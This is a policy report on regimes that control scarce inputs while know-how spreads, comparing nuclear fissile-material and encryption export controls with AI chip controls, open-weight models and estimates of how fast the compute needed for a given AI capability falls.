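# Governing technologies with scarce inputs and fast-spreading know-how

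## Scarce inputs, spreading know-how and the two precedents

Some technologies depend on a physical input that only a few suppliers can make, while knowledge of how to use it spreads within months or years. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the leading case. It runs on specialised chips from very few firms, but the methods for building AI systems circulate in research papers and software, and anyone can copy the systems once their makers release them. A government that wants to keep such a technology from certain users can control the input, the knowledge, or both. Officials can count physical items and stop them at a border, but they can't see a copied file cross it, and copying leaves the original in place.

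A *regime* is a set of rules and the agencies that enforce them. The *controlled input* is the physical item that the technology needs and the regime restricts. *Know-how* is the designs, methods, code and skills that people can copy or learn. A *mixed regime* controls a scarce input and leaves much or all of the related know-how unrestricted.

We can sort the technologies by how few suppliers the key input has and how fast the know-how spreads. Both are matters of degree and can change within a decade. Much of this framing comes from *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research institute RAND that compares technologies by, among other things, whether they have physical assets that governments can control.

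The scarce input for nuclear weapons is enriched uranium or plutonium. Few states could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). Nuclear know-how also spread, though more slowly than software does. The Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, by contrast has no significant scarce input because it runs on ordinary computers. Its know-how consists of mathematics and software, which a single publication can spread worldwide.

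DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA strands from a sequence that the customer supplies as text, falls in between. Laboratories commonly order strands from specialised companies, which gives governments a place to check orders. But these companies outnumber the makers of advanced chips, and genetic sequences and laboratory methods are openly published. Advanced AI depends on chips from very few makers, while its know-how spreads fast. Klyman and Piliero wrote in September 2024 that many models one generation behind the leaders were free to download.

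### Chips, compute, weights and licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images on screens, or close relatives of them. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI model, and engineers count it in operations, or FLOP. A hypothetical chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day. Ten thousand of them running continuously for a hundred days would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Training a leading model takes computation on this scale, so it requires a data centre, and a limit on chips can limit training.

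During training, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model without repeating the training, using far fewer chips. If anyone may download the file, the model is an *open-weight model*, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safety features by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little further on data they choose. A developer can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without the file by training another model on its outputs, which is called *distillation*.

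Horowitz and Kahn (2025) report in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that three companies dominated advanced chipmaking in mid-2025. The American firm NVIDIA led in design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) led in production and relied on machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to fade as Chinese firms catch up, and they dispute that chips resemble uranium at all.

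An *export control* is a rule that requires a government's permission, called an export licence, before an item, software or technical knowledge goes to certain destinations, users or uses. The burden varies a good deal. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes two American systems that grew up side by side during the Cold War. Under the State Department's munitions rules, an exporter needed approval for each sale and had to name the actual customer. This could take weeks or months and worked badly for firms that sold through resellers. The Commerce Department handled dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It set broader restrictions by type of product and country, and considered whether foreign suppliers would fill the gap. AI chips fall under the Commerce Department.

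By late 2026 the leading AI systems could complete long technical tasks on their own. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tests can measure. In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyberattack capability it labels "Critical".

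### Two precedents

The United States at first tried to keep both nuclear material and know-how to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and of the related processes and technical information, and it forbade exchanges with other nations on industrial uses. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly. With the Atoms for Peace initiative of 1953, the United States began sharing civilian technology, and in 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under it, states without nuclear arms agree not to acquire them, as part of a wider bargain with the states that have them. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1974 to restrain transfers of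 nuclear material. The United States still guards its weapon designs, but Vermeer finds that control efforts came to focus on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, which outsiders can monitor. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. Ten have had it so far, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The treaty had 191 states parties in May 2026, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). That conference ended without an agreed text, and its president called this third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

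In the case of encryption, the United States tried to restrict the know-how itself. Cryptography was almost entirely a military matter until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal power over research and publication. One of its employees warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could break export law. The university's lawyers reviewed the matter and the talk went ahead, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). After failing to win control over research, the government relied on licences for products and treated almost all encryption as a munition. In 1992 it agreed to quicker approval for software with keys of up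 to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month. In late 1996 the President moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department (Grimmett, *Encryption Export Controls*, 2001). On 14 January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any encryption product to non-government users, but kept technical reviews, embargoes and limits on sales to foreign governments. Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography, took part in this dispute and has also written about its history.

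### Matching a model to a technology

Vermeer compared these two histories with those of the Internet and genetic engineering. He chose the four because influential people were already proposing each as a model for governing AI, and because they differ widely. His main table summarizes them by four characteristics.

| Technology | Endangers safety or security | Has both civilian and military uses | Hard for new developers to enter | Has physical assets open to control |
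|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The genetic engineering row describes the field around 1975, when researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which joins segments from different organisms. It does not cover the companies that now make DNA to order. Vermeer also looks at whether a technology's uses are mainly public or private, whether people agree about its risks, and whether its developers form a community that could govern itself.

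Vermeer finds that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. He considers secrecy rules and intellectual property law necessary but not sufficient. A nuclear secret cannot be made secret again once it leaks, and a determined research programme can reach the same result without a leak. Export controls did not stop cryptographic algorithms and software from spreading, and American free-speech law put the legal basis of those controls in doubt. This evidence comes from four short histories and one analyst's yes-or-no judgements, so it is stronger support for the general pattern than for any particular cell of the table. For instance, encryption and the Internet both run on computer hardware, yet Vermeer lists only the Internet as having controllable physical assets. He concedes elsewhere that governments can nearly always find some physical object to act on. The usefulness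 of that object seems to depend on how specialised it is, and general-purpose computers give governments little control over encryption because everyone has them.

AI has no row in the table. Vermeer regards it as too varied for a single entry and offers conditional advice instead:

- If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor, then parts of the nuclear model may fit, possibly including an international agency like the IAEA. He adds that this would take agreement among states about the risks, which did not exist when he wrote.
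- If AI poses minimal risks, governments could fund research and leave most standards to private bodies, as they did with the Internet.
- If AI poses substantial risks but almost anyone can develop it, he points to genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on common rules. He warns against the course the United States took with encryption, which set national security against economic interest.

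Present-day AI meets parts of the nuclear condition and parts of the last one. Training a leading model takes large numbers of scarce chips, but open-weight models let people use capable systems they could never have trained. Vermeer has no separate model for this combination. Governments facing it turn to mixed regimes.

### Limits of the analogies

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. The same differences recur in these works: AI is software, it advances faster, private companies lead it, outsiders find it hard to verify, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it supplies a vocabulary for rivalry between states, shows which approaches failed, and helps bold proposals get considered, since statesmen once took similar ones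 seriously. Her selection rules favour that conclusion, since she excluded articles that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI.

Some of the limits Hatz reports come from using history as evidence. There was only one nuclear age, so nobody can test whether the number of nuclear states would have come closer to ten or to Kennedy's 25 without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She also notes that the favoured comparison has shifted from the discovery years of the 1940s to the later treaties and inspections, and she suspects that AI may change faster than scholars can agree on the right comparison.

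Other limits concern the line between what a regime permits and what it restricts. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use and that AI has none, because a system that helps chemists find medicines could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a historian's essay from RWTH Aachen, disputes that nuclear technology has such lines. It argues that most proliferation crises were about where the line lay, and that states drew it through long political and technical negotiation, often choosing instruments they could agree on over the most secure ones. Horowitz and Kahn raise a difficulty that negotiation would not remove. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so possession is a natural thing to forbid, but the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so whoever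 restricts it has to choose the level at which restrictions begin.

Picking that point is one of ten steps in designing and running a mixed regime:

1. Test whether the scarce input is open to control, given its suppliers and its substitutes.
2. Estimate how long the control will last before other suppliers or more efficient methods erode it.
3. Decide whether to restrict knowledge as well as the input.
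4. Decide who may have trained models, and whether developers may publish the weights.
5. Set the threshold at which control begins, and keep it current as the technology improves.
6. Bring in the other states that supply the input, and give buyers a reason to accept the rules.
7. Count the controlled items and check where they are.
8. Screen customers and orders before delivery.
9. Detect diversion and smuggling after it.
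10. Judge the results, and decide when to loosen the controls.

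## Testing whether the scarce input can be controlled

A regime that restricts a physical input gives little protection if its targets can do without the input, hide it, buy it elsewhere or make their own. Horowitz and Kahn put the condition in one line: an export cartel works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. An official who wants to know whether a technology meets that condition has five things to find out:

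- whether the dangerous use needs the input at every stage, or only at some
- whether the input is a physical thing that outsiders can detect and count
- whether few suppliers make it
- whether the substitutes are poor
- whether a state that the regime shuts out would take long to make its own

The answers are matters of degree and depend on the target. A large industrial state might build a chip factory, but no terrorist group will. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar list to rate the inputs to AI, by judgement rather than measurement. Its criteria are whether an input is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. The paper rates compute high on all four, and data, algorithms and skilled people high on none.

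### Fissile material

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, did most of the work. In March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It starts from the fact that nobody could produce material for explosives or power on a useful scale without uranium. If clay or iron had served as well, it argued, protection would have been vastly more difficult. Because uranium was indispensable, the problem was limited, and governments knew which material to watch.

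The consultants considered an agreement that would let each nation run reactors for heat or power but forbid it to put the resulting plutonium into bombs. They concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion under such an agreement, and that the ban would itself encourage evasion. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium wherever these occurred in useful quantities. The authority would also keep surveying for new deposits and study how to recover the metals from poor sources. In other words, the consultants expected substitutes for rich ore to be found and wanted the authority to find them first.

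Governments never created the authority. The IAEA inspects plants that nations own, and that is close to the arrangement the consultants had judged unsafe.

The consultants, Oppenheimer among them, also counted knowledge as one element of the American monopoly and accepted that sharing it could speed up a rival. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, later ran an experiment that bears on how much that knowledge mattered. In the spring of 1964, before China's first test, the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team could use the laboratory's computers but communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that the members' facial expressions could not give them hints.

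Dobson and Selden completed their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them only after their last briefing that the device would have worked. The National Security Archive (2025), a private institute that publishes declassified documents, released further records of this "Nth Country Experiment". An appendix on costs lists plutonium production as the major expense.

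This was a single trial, and it produced only a design on paper. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also doubted that even stolen blueprints would transfer much understanding. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about designs would not hold back a state with able scientists for long, but much weaker evidence about a state without them or about building a working bomb from a design. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, as the most significant barrier.

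### The centrifuge and supply-side control

For some years fissile material easily passed all five tests. Few states could afford a plant to enrich uranium, and none could have hidden one. The American plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the fissile form of uranium from the common one, made much smaller enrichment plants possible. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, as saying that by the 1960s a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He puts the price of such a plant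 in 2014 at perhaps $20 million.

American officials had seen the danger by the mid-1950s, when the State Department opposed Brazil's access to centrifuges. The National Security Archive treats this as an early case of what became a general policy of denial. In 1960 Charles Sullivan, a State Department adviser, warned that a number of countries could use an unclassified centrifuge process openly or in secret. A Union Carbide study, included in the Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, estimated that highly industrial countries such as Sweden would need about 5 years to do so, intermediate ones such as Brazil about 6.5, and non-industrial ones such as Egypt about 8. The last group would also need an advanced country's help and would struggle to keep the plant wholly secret.

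Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the policy of denial has since become much less effective. He finds that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. A clandestine programme is also very hard to detect. He draws on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and on formerly secret British and American studies. For the history, he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he told MIT News in *3 Questions*. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. He explains that the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same while states' ordinary industrial skill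 kept growing, and that this skill caught up in the 1970s and 1980s.

Kemp concludes that governments should focus more on why states want nuclear weapons. Most countries that could build them have not, including Italy and Sweden, and he credits their economic and security ties and the norm against nuclear arms. He does not want to abolish the controls, which still slow the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, as Nextgov reports. They can also add to the problems of a badly run programme, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's.

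The argument has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945, according to LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, and Kemp's article did not end it. The fullest reply comes from the political scientist Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. He points out that to use a technology it has acquired, a state also needs *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain by practice and can't write down, and an industry and a government able to run a long, complicated programme.

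Montgomery's main case is the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who took centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge of its own to follow them. Its eventual design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed a simple centrifuge themselves. Khan's customers also bought the same parts, which gave intelligence agencies a pattern to look for. By 2000 the American and British agencies knew that he was shipping to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory and had the ship intercepted. Montgomery calls the net effect of the spread of centrifuges a success for non-proliferation. He also answers the point about secrecy by noting that a hall full of centrifuges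 gives off heat, which analysts probably used to find a hidden North Korean enrichment site.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The figures of six years and two are Kemp's own estimates, which Montgomery borrows. They show that imported plans served Pakistan badly and that countries working alone did well, and export controls have little effect on a country working alone. Montgomery's stronger argument is that weak organisations fail even with help. He also asks why so few states have the bomb, but this doesn't show which account is right, because the number would be just as small if other states could build one but didn't want to. The nuclear case therefore gives a qualified answer on whether the scarce input can be controlled. Fissile material is still indispensable, and *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing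 it as the hardest step in building a weapon. But the assumption that outsiders need decades and foreign equipment to produce it has weakened.

### AI chips

Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations and GPT-4 with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times as many. He thinks another ten-thousandfold increase is possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of top chips and about 5 gigawatts of power. He acknowledges that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if more computation stopped yielding better models, or if large clusters became unnecessary because algorithms improved or training could be spread over many sites.

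Sastry and colleagues estimate that once a model has been trained, running a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. They add that some specialised models with dangerous abilities take little computation even to train. Dangerous use therefore depends on scarce chips only for training the most capable general models.

Large AI sites, like Oak Ridge, use enough power to be relatively easy to detect. Sastry and colleagues consider a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, the leading type when they wrote. Each housing of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 housings would draw about 25.5 megawatts, before cooling and networking. In 2023, only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts. An owner might still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector can't learn which models run there just by finding it. Single chips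 are harder to find than nuclear material because they emit no radiation for a port scanner to pick up.

Whoever holds a chip can cut off other users by unplugging it, and two users can't have the same computing power at the same moment. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. The controlled chips are also a narrow class, unlike the ordinary computers that run encryption. Belfield reports an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

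Concentration is the strongest part of the case. Sastry and colleagues collected these figures for three steps of the chain:

| Step | Leading supplier | Share | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of data-centre GPUs | NVIDIA (United States) | Over 90% | 2021–2023 |
| Contract manufacture at the 10-nanometre generation and below | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90%, with Samsung making the rest | 2020 |
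| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole maker | 2022–2023 |

The shares are several years old, but Horowitz and Kahn still found the three companies dominant in mid-2025. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which is one reason supply can't expand quickly.

Belfield compares this chain with the nuclear one. Citing a 2019 count by Doyle, he writes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip chain have one to three. The firms at those steps are in a few friendly countries: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Having fewer firms means fewer governments to persuade and fewer sellers to watch, but the comparison leaves out ways to do without those suppliers. Kemp found that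 states could build a basic centrifuge without controlled materials, and the number of companies making a controlled item hardly matters against such a state. Similarly, a chip step with one maker gives control only as long as nobody finds another way to do that step.

EUV lithography may have a substitute. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV machines, at a significant loss of efficiency. A buyer might also use more chips that are less capable, or rely on more efficient algorithms. All of these make a given amount of useful computation more expensive, but still possible. An indispensable element like uranium has no similar range of inferior replacements, so AI chips are harder to control than fissile material in this respect.

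### Making chips outside the regime

China has the strongest reason to build its own chip supply chain and the industry to attempt it. The United States and its allies restrict both chips and the tools for making them. Belfield lists the main bottlenecks as wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips), design software, EUV machines and advanced optics. The most advanced AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory*, which is fast memory in the same package as the processor, because a processor that receives data too slowly wastes much of its speed.

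Since a finished chip needs all of these, the scarcest one sets the output. Suppose that a country's factories process *W* wafers a year, that each wafer holds *n* processors, and that a share *y* of them work. Suppose also that the country can obtain *M* stacks of high-bandwidth memory and that each chip takes *s*. Then

annual output = the smaller of *W* × *n* × *y* and *M* ÷ *s*.

In an invented example, a country's factories process 100,000 wafers with 60 processors on each, and 40% of the processors work. That gives 2.4 million working processors. If the country can get 9 million memory stacks and each chip needs six, it can finish only 1.5 million chips, and a new processor factory would not raise that number. To compare this output with production elsewhere, an analyst also has to multiply it by the performance of each chip. An announcement that a Chinese firm has matched a foreign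 chip is therefore only part of the evidence, because it leaves out the share of processors that work, the memory supply and the number of chips made.

Forecasts of how long China will need differ widely. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that most assessments put a domestic Chinese supply years if not decades away, despite large investment, and noted that the present supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Horowitz and Kahn, who expect the present suppliers' lead to fade, wrote in June 2025 that it was already only partial, since slightly less advanced but still highly effective expertise was spreading quickly. They didn't say when China would catch up or give figures for its output. Neither forecast can show how far Chinese firms had come by the second half of 2026. Determining that requires current numbers for each term in the calculation above. An official who relies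 on either forecast instead is assuming the answer to the most contested of the five tests.

Belfield adds that the rapid turnover of chips favours the controlling states. New generations appear so quickly that a stockpile goes out of date within years or even months, so a buyer has to keep buying new chips. Enriched uranium, by contrast, stays useful, so a state that has acquired enough of it for a bomb no longer depends on its supplier.

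### The dispute over the uranium analogy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat AI chips much as they treat fissile material. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose that states track shipments and inventories, know reliably where high-end chips are, and stop smuggling to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For rival great powers, they rely instead on the mutual threat to sabotage each other's AI projects.

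Hendrycks and colleagues avoid one objection by targeting terrorists and small states. These can't make chips, so the plan doesn't require China to be unable to make them. It does require every capable producer, eventually including China, to keep its chips from such buyers. A harder problem is that a terrorist group doesn't need to train a leading model. It can run a stolen or freely downloadable one on a few dozen chips, far fewer than tracking could reliably catch. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and pair chip security with protection of the weights. The uranium comparison therefore holds for training new models but not for using existing ones, so their plan depends on protecting weights at least as much as on controlling chips.

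Horowitz and Kahn object to the comparison because, they argue, AI has no excludable input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. That claim is too strong for chips, since a supplier can refuse to sell a chip and an owner can refuse to share it. They support it by arguing that smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China and that other producers will catch up, but these points concern how completely and for how long others can be excluded. Horowitz and Kahn also overstate how excludable the nuclear inputs are. They describe plutonium and enriched uranium as scarce minerals, but states manufacture both, and Kemp found that the ability to do so was spreading.

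The two camps disagree less about the practical effect of controls than their language suggests. Horowitz and Kahn grant that export controls give the controlling country a limited period of time. Sastry and colleagues favour using compute as a lever, but they also expect it to influence when others gain a capability, not whether they do.

The claim that AI's value is continuous holds up better, but it partly undercuts Horowitz and Kahn's own case. If value rises gradually with computing power, halving a rival's supply achieves something, and a few thousand smuggled chips do limited damage. In the nuclear case, diverting enough material for one bomb can undo the whole effort. Continuity makes chip controls harder to define but more tolerant of leaks. The exception is a specific dangerous ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, which a group either has or lacks. Horowitz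 and Kahn consider it uncertain whether that risk is real. If it is, one leaked set of model weights matters more than a shipload of chips.

Sastry and colleagues correct the nuclear analogy. Chips do the processing, so they correspond to centrifuges, and data centres correspond to enrichment plants. The trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium, with the important difference that anyone who has the model can copy it. The relevant precedent for chip control is therefore the attempt to deny states centrifuges, which Kemp judges the weakest part of the nuclear regime.

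Kemp's explanation for that weakness also points to a difference between centrifuges and chips. A 1960s centrifuge is still good enough for making a bomb, so outsiders had decades to reach a fixed standard. A state that wants to train the world's leading models has to match a standard that rises every year. But a state or group that wants only a particular ability, at a level the leaders have already passed, has a fixed target like Kemp's 14 countries did. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to make such abilities achievable on computers that no regime covers.

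## Estimating how long the control will last

Chip controls keep a capability from outsiders only while it requires more computing power than they can get, and the amount required falls every year. For example, the cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

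### The access and performance effects

The fall has two causes. A dollar buys more operations as hardware improves, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. Pilz and colleagues write this as a chain. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*) operations, and *b* operations give a model with performance *p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*b*), so

*p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*)).

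Both functions rise over time. A developer can therefore reach the same performance for less money, which lets more developers reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A developer can also reach higher performance for the same money, which they call the *performance effect*.

Suppose that a dangerous ability, X, appears once a model passes some level of performance. A company that spends heavily on training gets there first. As efficiency improves, a mid-sized firm can reach X a few years later, and an individual a few years after that. But the company benefits from the same improvements, so by the time the individual has X, the company is still far ahead and may have come across a second dangerous ability, Y.

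A control may therefore be good enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but not for one trying to keep a bioweapon ability away from terrorists. The lead does offer some protection, because its holder can use the stronger model to find and repair software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this always works, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. The lead also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them little since.

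### The wait for an actor with a fixed budget

Suppose a capability costs *k* times what an actor can spend, and the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it costs *k* ÷ *g<sup>t</sup>* budgets. The actor can afford it when that equals one, so the wait is

*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*.

Published values of *g* differ by a factor of twenty. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) puts it at about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which has the same lead author, gives 6 by its main method, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The highest values are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk.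 It gives 16 by one way of averaging the data and about 60 by another.

| Estimate | *g* | Wait if *k* = 100 | Extra wait if controls make compute ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, as listed by Epoch AI | 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

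The last column separates the delay caused by the control from the delay caused by the actor's limited budget. The *time bought* is the time between a capability's first appearance and its acquisition by the actors a regime is meant to exclude, and some of that delay would occur without any regime. Controls that make compute *m* times as expensive multiply *k* by *m*, which adds ln *m* ÷ ln *g* to the wait. Because the added wait is logarithmic in *m*, even a severe control adds a modest amount. Raising the cost a hundredfold instead of tenfold only doubles the extra wait.

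These values of *g* cover algorithms and data but not cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on GPUs used for machine learning doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. For an actor with a fixed dollar budget and free access to new chips, including this growth cuts the first wait in the table from 4.2 years to 3.2. An export control can withhold the hardware improvement, but it can do much less to restrict access to the algorithms.

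### Why the estimates differ

The estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Using data from 2012 to 2023, they estimated how much smaller the model and its training data could become without a loss of performance. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from *post-training*, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering.

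MIRI also set out to measure catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Followers know the capability is possible, and they can train on the outputs of existing models. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained on such outputs, because its subject was how performance depends on a model's own final training run. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for an official who wants to know when a capability will spread.

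The estimate is also noisy. For each score on an index of ten tests, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that score and fits a line through the successive records. The yearly fall in compute ranges from about 2-fold at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. The figure of 60 is a mean whose weights the author chose by judgement, so the median of 16 is the safer figure. One reader objected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, produced the result. When the author removed them, the weighted mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew that objection.

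A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes the fast estimates more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. However, the newer model writes much longer answers, and the extra compute needed to generate them offsets part of the saving in training. The MIRI analysis leaves out this extra compute.

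The lower estimates aren't firm either. Epoch AI reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 around the figure of 3. The figure of 6 is based on twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama, and when Ho and colleagues tried a method like MIRI's, their middle estimate was about 10. The final estimate in the Epoch AI post is also about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. For *k* = 100, that means a wait of about two years, with a range of fourteen months to six and a half years. The evidence is much too imprecise to support a plan that depends on one value of *g*.

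A small actor may also benefit less than these averages imply. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and by a factor of 26 in runs of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If savings keep growing with scale, much of the measured progress has gone to developers who were scaling up anyway, and *g* is lower for an actor who can't scale up. But the experiments stopped far below the size of a modern training run. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which might also help small developers.

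### The measured lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models can be used to check the formula, because outsiders can test them and most of their developers spend far less than the leaders. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It compared the models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

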